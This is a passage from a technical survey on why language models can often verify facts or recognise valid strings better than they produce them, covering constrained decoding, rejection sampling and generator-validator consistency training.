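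All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. At some stages, verification was well above chance while production was still near zero, so guessing between two answers does not fully explain the gap. With more training, production usually caught up, though the smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. The training loss fell steadily and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

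Part of the explanation may be that verification needs less detailed knowledge. To accept Hoibalbali, a model only has to recognise that the name goes with the disease, but to produce it, the model has to get every token of an unfamiliar name right. The false statements were also fairly easy to reject because they paired an invented name with a real one, such as Hoibalbali with malaria. A harder test would pair the disease with the cure for another invented disease, so that both names had appeared in training.

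Facts also differ from string patterns in how a model can check them, which matters for transfer. Each fact appeared in ten training sentences, so a model could verify it from memory. A pattern can have infinitely many members, and a recogniser has to judge strings it has never seen.

Unlike some other studies, *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between recognising and producing facts for Qwen 2 on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues, who note this result, think the model may have seen those facts often enough to produce them as well as it recognises them.

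### Forgetting and updating facts

Verification also lasted longer than production when Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Production of the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined slowly and then levelled off. Verification stayed higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. The models' loss on the original sentences rose as production failed, but it did not predict how well the models could still verify the facts.

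In another experiment, training on one skill changed the two abilities in different ways. The researchers changed the answer in every training sentence and trained the models on the new version. The models switched to producing the new answer and almost never gave the old one, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both.

This resembles the problem of learning a language only from strings that belong to it. The new sentences state that one answer is correct, but none states that the old answer is now wrong. Accepting both answers may be reasonable for some facts, since a disease can have two cures, but it is more clearly a mistake when only one answer can be true, as with the score of a game. Adding sentences that reject the old answer would test whether missing negative examples cause the problem.

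### Facts in larger models

Davidson and colleagues also tested the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families, which were leading commercial models in early 2026. They could not control these models' training, so they compared facts that probably appear in training text at different frequencies. Closing values of the S&P 500 share index get wide coverage, basketball scores get less, and winning lottery numbers get very little. The facts dated from 2002 to 2024, and later ones usually get more coverage online.

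The results followed the same order as in the controlled experiment. For the most obscure facts, the models could neither verify nor produce answers. For facts with more coverage, they could verify answers but not reliably produce them, and for those with the most coverage they could do both. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

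The gaps that Davidson and colleagues report for whole models do not correct for guessing, which is right half the time in verification and almost never in production. The last column below makes that correction to the averages over the three kinds of fact:

| Model | Production | Verification | Verification, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 73 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30 | 63 | 26 |
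| GPT-5.4 nano | 0 | 39 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 34 |

After the correction, five of the six models score about the same on both tasks. The exception, GPT-5.4 nano, often refused to answer in the production test but never refused to give a verdict. A gap can still exist for particular facts. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 has a corrected verification score of 68 and a production score of 50, a difference larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

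The size of the gap also depends on how far the incorrect options are from the truth. False share-index values were within 2% of the true value, and false basketball scores were off by up to ten points. A model that roughly remembers the result can reject many of these and still fail to produce the exact figure. Smaller errors in the false options would make verification harder without affecting production.

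A test on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States, checked whether models keep old answers after a fact changes. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position in a nearby week than a random song from the top ten, especially if the nearby week was the one just before or after. Such a song was probably close to that position in the target week too, which makes it harder to reject even without any change in the facts. For Gemini 3 Flash, songs from later weeks caused about as much confusion as songs from earlier ones, so the cause may be that the facts are similar rather than that one replaced the other.

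## Turning recognition into production

If a model recognises a pattern better than it produces strings that match it, one remedy is to have it write many strings and keep only those that pass a check. A check can also block invalid symbols as the model writes, or provide a signal for further training. If one of these methods works, that is evidence about what caused the gap, and the strength of the evidence depends on whether an outside program or the model itself does the checking.

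### Sampling and filtering

If a share v of a model's strings match the pattern and the checker makes no mistakes, the model needs 1/v tries on average to produce a match. If v is 5%, that is 20 tries. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B wrote test files for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 matched the required grammar. At that rate, a valid file takes 250 tries on average, and there is a 37% chance that 250 tries produce none.

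A checker's mistakes matter most when few of the model's strings are valid. Suppose that 5% are valid, and that the checker accepts 90% of valid strings and 10% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 strings, it accepts 45 of the 50 valid ones and 95 of the 950 invalid ones, so only 45 of the 140 accepted strings, or 32%, are valid. If it accepted 1% of invalid strings instead, 83% of the accepted strings would be valid.

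Writing more strings cannot raise these shares. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a member when a system writes N strings and picks one at random from those the checker accepts:

success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the chance that a string is a member and the checker accepts it, and s is the chance that the checker accepts a string of either kind. The first factor is the checker's precision, the valid share of what it accepts. The second is the chance that it accepts anything at all. For a valid rate of 5%, the formula gives:

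| Strings written | Perfect checker | Accepts 1% of non-members | Accepts 10% of non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 78% | 32% |
| No limit | 100% | 83% | 32% |

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses the same limit to measure how much a checker can add, by comparing the checker's precision with the model's accuracy without it.

The checker that accepts 1% of non-members also becomes less useful as the task gets harder. When only 0.1% of the generated strings are valid, only 8% of the strings it accepts are valid, so a string that passes only after many tries deserves suspicion. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-examined accepted answers to mathematics problems, and the share of wrong answers grew with the number of attempts the model had needed.

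A model's average valid rate can also hide requests that it almost never gets right. Llama 3 8B solves a problem from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce a correct solution for 96% of them. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With far more samples, 98% of the problems have at least one correct solution, but the most common answer is right only about 43% of the time.

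Checking each string several times helps if the errors are independent. In the example with 10% false acceptance, a majority vote of three independent checks raises the valid share from 32% to 65%. If the checker makes the same mistakes every time, voting changes nothing. Voting can also lower the valid share. Suppose one non-member in six has a 60% chance of passing each check, and the others never pass. A single check accepts 10% of non-members, but a majority vote of very many checks accepts all of that sixth, and the valid share falls to 24%. Iyengar found that at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers on one set of mathematics problems.

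### Blocking symbols as the model writes

Constrained decoding applies the check before the model picks each token. A program sets to zero the probability of every token that cannot lead to a matching string, then rescales the rest. This is also called masking.

Masking requires a test of whether a partial string can still be extended to match the pattern. If the pattern is 01 repeated, a test for whole strings would reject 010, even though adding a 1 completes it. Testing partial strings is quick for a finite automaton but not for the knapsack pattern.

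Even a perfect test of whether a beginning can be completed may not help if the model gives the required ending zero probability. Botta and colleagues show this with strings that must contain an even number of ones. In a 20-bit version, the model writes 19 random bits and then always adds the bit that makes the number odd, except after one secret 19-bit beginning. Every beginning passes the test because a valid ending exists, so the test doesn't help find the secret one. The number of calls needed to find it grows exponentially with the length of the string.

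Masking also changes how often the model writes each member. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-bit pattern whose 17 members are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. If the model picks each bit at random, filtering whole strings gives each member a probability of 1/17. With masking, the model still starts with 0 half the time and must then write four more 0s, so 00000 makes up half of its output.

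The remedy is to weight each symbol by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would end with a member. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the general rule, where h(u) is that chance after the beginning u:

p(s after u, given that the string is a member) = p(s after u) × h(us) / h(u)

In the five-bit pattern, h is 1/16 after 0 and 1 after 1, which gives the first 0 its correct probability of 1/17. Masking treats both values of h as 1. Masking does not distort the probabilities when a model writes five random symbols under the divisible-by-3 pattern, because h is one third after every unfinished beginning. In general, h can be as hard to compute as the next-symbol probabilities in the formula example.

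Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues correct the distortion without computing h. They start with a string generated under masking, cut it at a random point, and regenerate the rest under masking. They then accept or reject the new string according to how probable it is under the original model and how likely masking is to produce it. In the five-bit example, if the method regenerates the whole string each time, it always accepts a move from 00000 to another member but accepts the reverse move only one time in 16. With enough steps, the distribution approaches the correct one.

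Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate h. For each grammar, they draw 1,000 strings without masking, label each as valid or invalid, and train the model on the parser's state and the candidate next token. Across their grammars, the divergence from the correct distribution was about four to five times lower than with masking, and generating strings took at most 1.25 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself by reinforcement learning with masking on, so rewards for whole strings affect its choices among the allowed tokens.

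### Adaptive weighted rejection sampling

A language model may have more than 100,000 tokens, and checking each one at every step is slow unless the pattern allows shortcuts. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, check only the tokens that the model is likely to pick:

1. Draw a token from the model's probabilities and test whether the string can still become a member.
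2. If it fails, remove that token and draw again from the rest. The first token that passes becomes the next token of the string.
3. Keep drawing, without restoring the removed tokens, until a token passes again. It may be the same one.
4. Estimate the total probability of all allowed tokens as (1 − r) / (n + 1). Here r is the original probability of the tokens removed before the first success, and n is the number removed in both rounds.
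5. Do this for several unfinished strings at once and multiply each string's weight by its estimate. From time to time, drop strings with low weights and copy those with high ones.

Suppose a, b and c have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only b is allowed. If the program draws a, removes it, and then draws b twice, the estimate is (1 − 0.6) / 2, or 0.2. Other runs give estimates from 0.1 to 1, and the average over all runs is exactly 0.3, the true value.

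A low estimate suggests that the string is heading for a dead end. For example, if no word may exceed five letters, a model that has written "30-yr fixed mortg" has not yet broken the rule but has no natural way to continue. The weights shift computation to more promising strings.

Lipkin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on over 400 patterns with features that finite automata cannot handle, such as nesting of any depth:

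| Method | Valid strings | Seconds per string or group |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 57.0% | 0.10 |
| Ten strings, then filtering | 78.1% | 0.28 |
| Masking every token | 97.8% | 6.91 |
| Adaptive rejection, no weights | 99.3% | 0.13 |
| Adaptive rejection with weights, five strings | 99.0% | 0.36 |

Filtering reached only 78.1%, so the model wrote no member in ten tries for about a fifth of the patterns. If the model had a 57% valid rate on every pattern, ten tries would almost always include a member. The steps without weights give the same distribution as full masking and were about 50 times faster, because the program usually had to check only two or three tokens.

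The weights made no difference here because the test of beginnings was exact. They mattered more when the test let through beginnings that could not be completed. When the model had to write an agent's goal in a planning language, accuracy was 3% without constraints, 18% with adaptive rejection alone and 53% with weights.

### Steering a diffusion model with an automaton

A continuous diffusion model works on the whole text at once, so it has no beginning to test. It starts with random numbers for every position and gradually adjusts them until they stand for words. In *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) steer this process with an automaton.

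At each step, the model's numbers give a probability for every token at every position. The program uses the automaton to add up the probabilities of all matching strings. Take the pattern `c(a|u)t`, which matches cat and cut. If the first position gives c a probability of 0.7, the second gives a 0.3 and u 0.5, and the third gives t 0.5, the chance of a match is:

0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.28

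The program then works out which small changes to the numbers would raise this chance, and adjusts the model in that direction. For longer strings, it tracks the probability of each automaton state from one position to the next instead of listing the matching strings.

Kim and colleagues tested 180 regular expressions with texts of 64 tokens. The method satisfied 68% of constraints on JSON, a common data format, and 93% of constraints on English text, such as a requirement to end with a particular word. GPT-2 Large with masking satisfied 77% of the JSON constraints and 21% of the English ones. Masking often failed on English because it cannot force a model to complete the pattern. If the second word had to be "cat", GPT-2 might keep adding letters to the first word until it reached the length limit. The steering method took two to three times as long as unconstrained writing.

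The same study shows that a fairly good recogniser may contribute little to production. Kim and colleagues also trained three neural classifiers to steer the diffusion model in place of the automaton. The classifiers had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.81, but steering with them never produced valid JSON and satisfied at most 2.3% of the English constraints. The best classifier's average score for the strings rose from 0.4 to 0.6 during steering, but the strings mostly stayed invalid. A classifier can distinguish many matching strings from non-matching ones by features that correlate with a match, and a generator can add those features without completing the pattern.

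### Training a model's two modes to agree

Another approach is to change the model so that what it writes matches what it accepts. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues made an early attempt in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (2023). They asked a model for an answer, then asked it to judge that answer. In some tasks they requested a wrong answer half the time, so that a model could not appear consistent by accepting everything. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time in June 2023.

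Their method, consistency fine-tuning, keeps only the examples on which the two modes agree and trains the model to make both responses more probable:

maximise log p(answer after the question) + log p(verdict after the answer)

The method needs no labelled answers. Li and colleagues applied it to Alpaca 30B on six tasks, including arithmetic, trivia and changing the style of a text. After three rounds, agreement rose from 65% to 94%. The quality of the written answers improved by 14% on average and the accuracy of the verdicts by 6.5%.

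This method covers only answers that the model writes. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares scores for many possible answers, including unlikely ones. It measures the generator-validator gap as the correlation between the probability the model gives each answer when writing and how strongly it favours "Yes" when judging that answer. For example, Gemma 2 2B made "fruit" its most probable completion of "Olives are a kind of", but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

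RankAlign takes two question-and-answer pairs, one of which the model is clearly more likely to write. It then trains the model to give "Yes" a higher probability for that pair:

loss = −log σ(β × (log p(Yes for the likelier answer) − log p(Yes for the other)))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss is small when the verdicts have the same order as the writing probabilities. Minimising it trains recognition to follow production. Rodriguez and colleagues also tried training the writing probabilities to follow the verdicts.

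They used four tasks (naming a broader category, finding synonyms, predicting a passage's last word and answering trivia questions) and three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. RankAlign raised the correlation by 31.8 points on average, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The results for Gemma 2 2B on two tasks show what happened to the answers themselves. The rank score is 100 if the correct answer is always the model's most probable one:

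| Training | Categories, correlation | Categories, rank score | Trivia, correlation | Trivia, rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 52.8 |
| Verdicts follow writing | 94.2 | 22.1 | 56.8 | 9.6 |
| Writing follows verdicts | 87.1 | 43.1 | 29.9 | 17.0 |

Training the writing probabilities to follow the verdicts more than doubled the rank score for categories, so recognition improved production there. On trivia, the same training cut the score by two thirds, even though recognition and production agreed more.

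### Several correct answers

When a question has several correct answers, a model's raw probability of writing an answer is a poor match for its verdict on that answer. A model can give full marks to every noble gas when judging, but when asked to name one, it has to divide its probability among them. It will probably name helium far more often than oganesson. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called FLORA that accounts for this competition between correct answers.

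They imagine an agent that is unsure which set of answers is correct. Its confidence in an answer is the total probability of the sets that contain it. When it writes, it picks a set according to those probabilities and then chooses an answer from that set. When asked for a wrong answer, it chooses one from outside the set. These assumptions lead to:

odds that y is valid = (p(y when asked for a correct answer) / p(y when asked for a wrong one)) × r

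The factor r compares how readily the agent names y in the two situations. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that r is close to 1, but they cannot check this directly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model names helium 40% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 2% of the time when asked for an element that isn't one. The figures are 0.1% and 0.005% for oganesson, and 1% and 20% for hydrogen. When asked for a noble gas, the model names hydrogen more often than oganesson, but the ratio of the first figure to the second is 20 for both noble gases and only 0.05 for hydrogen.

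FLORA trains the logarithm of this ratio to rank pairs of answers in the same order as the model's verdicts. A version that needs less computation divides by the answer's probability when no question is given. Training also uses labelled answers and verdicts, and leaves out labelled pairs that the model's verdicts rank wrongly. The tasks were following instructions with checkable requirements, writing short Python programs, and naming members of a category.

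The table gives the AUC, in percent, of the corrected writing scores. It uses the better of the two versions of FLORA for each row, which slightly favours the method:

| Task and model | Untrained | Fine-tuning on labels | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 85.1 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3.5 9B | 69.3 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| Python, Gemma 4 31B | 72.9 | 84.5 | 86.9 | 94.2 |
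| Python, Qwen 3.5 9B | 65.7 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| Categories, Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 | 88.1 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| Categories, Qwen 3.5 9B | 73.5 | 82.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

The correction alone raised the AUC for Gemma 2 9B on instructions from about 58% to about 80% before any training. Much of the apparent gap in that case came from comparing the wrong scores, as expected under the single-ability view.

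These gains are in recognition, because the AUC measures how well the writing probabilities rank strings that someone else supplied. Rodriguez and colleagues note that the gains do not show an effect on the answer the model would write first. A higher valid rate on new requests would be direct evidence that production had improved.

### Agreement without accuracy

Two modes can agree because both are wrong, for example if a model miscounts c in the divisible-by-3 pattern both times. Training for agreement would then reinforce the mistake. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and one of their tasks shows signs of it. The model had to change one number in a sum such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 to reach a given total. Between the first and third rounds of training, agreement rose from 82% to 97%, while the share of correct written answers fell from 63% to 48%, still slightly above the 44% before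 training.

Agreement is a useful filter only if the model accepts its correct answers more often than its wrong ones. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, and it accepts 80% of those. If it also accepts 20% of its wrong answers, 90% of the answers it accepts are correct, and training on them should help. If it accepts all of its wrong answers, only 65% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 70% without a filter.

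### Outside checkers and the model's own judgement

With an outside checker, even a generator that has learned nothing can produce matching strings. For example, a program that picks letters at random never breaks the divisible-by-3 pattern if an automaton blocks the wrong endings. When Lipkin and colleagues raised the share of valid outputs from 57% to 99%, the checker supplied the knowledge of the pattern. Their result shows that the model could produce matching strings and lacked only a way to search for them. It does not show whether the model could have recognised them.

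Success when filtering with the model's own verdicts is stronger evidence. Suppose a model completes 60% of divisible-by-3 strings correctly, and its verdicts are right for 95% of both members and non-members. Out of 1,000 completions, it accepts 570 of the 600 members and 20 of the 400 non-members. Keeping only the accepted strings raises the valid rate to 97% and takes about 1.7 tries per accepted string. Accepting strings at random would leave the rate at 60%, so the improvement must come from knowledge of the pattern that the model already had but did not fully use when writing.

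This conclusion holds only if nobody taught the model the verdicts for this purpose. FLORA and the verification-only training that helped some models solve mathematics problems both use labels, so part of those gains may come from new knowledge. The model should also be allowed no more written reasoning when judging than when writing.

A failure is harder to interpret, because a model may judge sampled strings well but accept most of its own mistakes. If the model in the example accepted 300 of its 400 non-members, filtering would raise the valid rate only to 66%. Filtering the same 1,000 strings with an automaton would show that they included enough members and that the model's misclassifications caused the failure.

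The model's verdicts may also add little to the probabilities it assigns when writing. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared models' judgements of their own answers with scores based on each answer's probability. For several models, especially Qwen 7B, the judgements were clearly better than the average probability per token. Their advantage over the probability of the whole answer was much smaller, and on one of the two question sets they were unreliable across models and, for some models, across prompt wordings.
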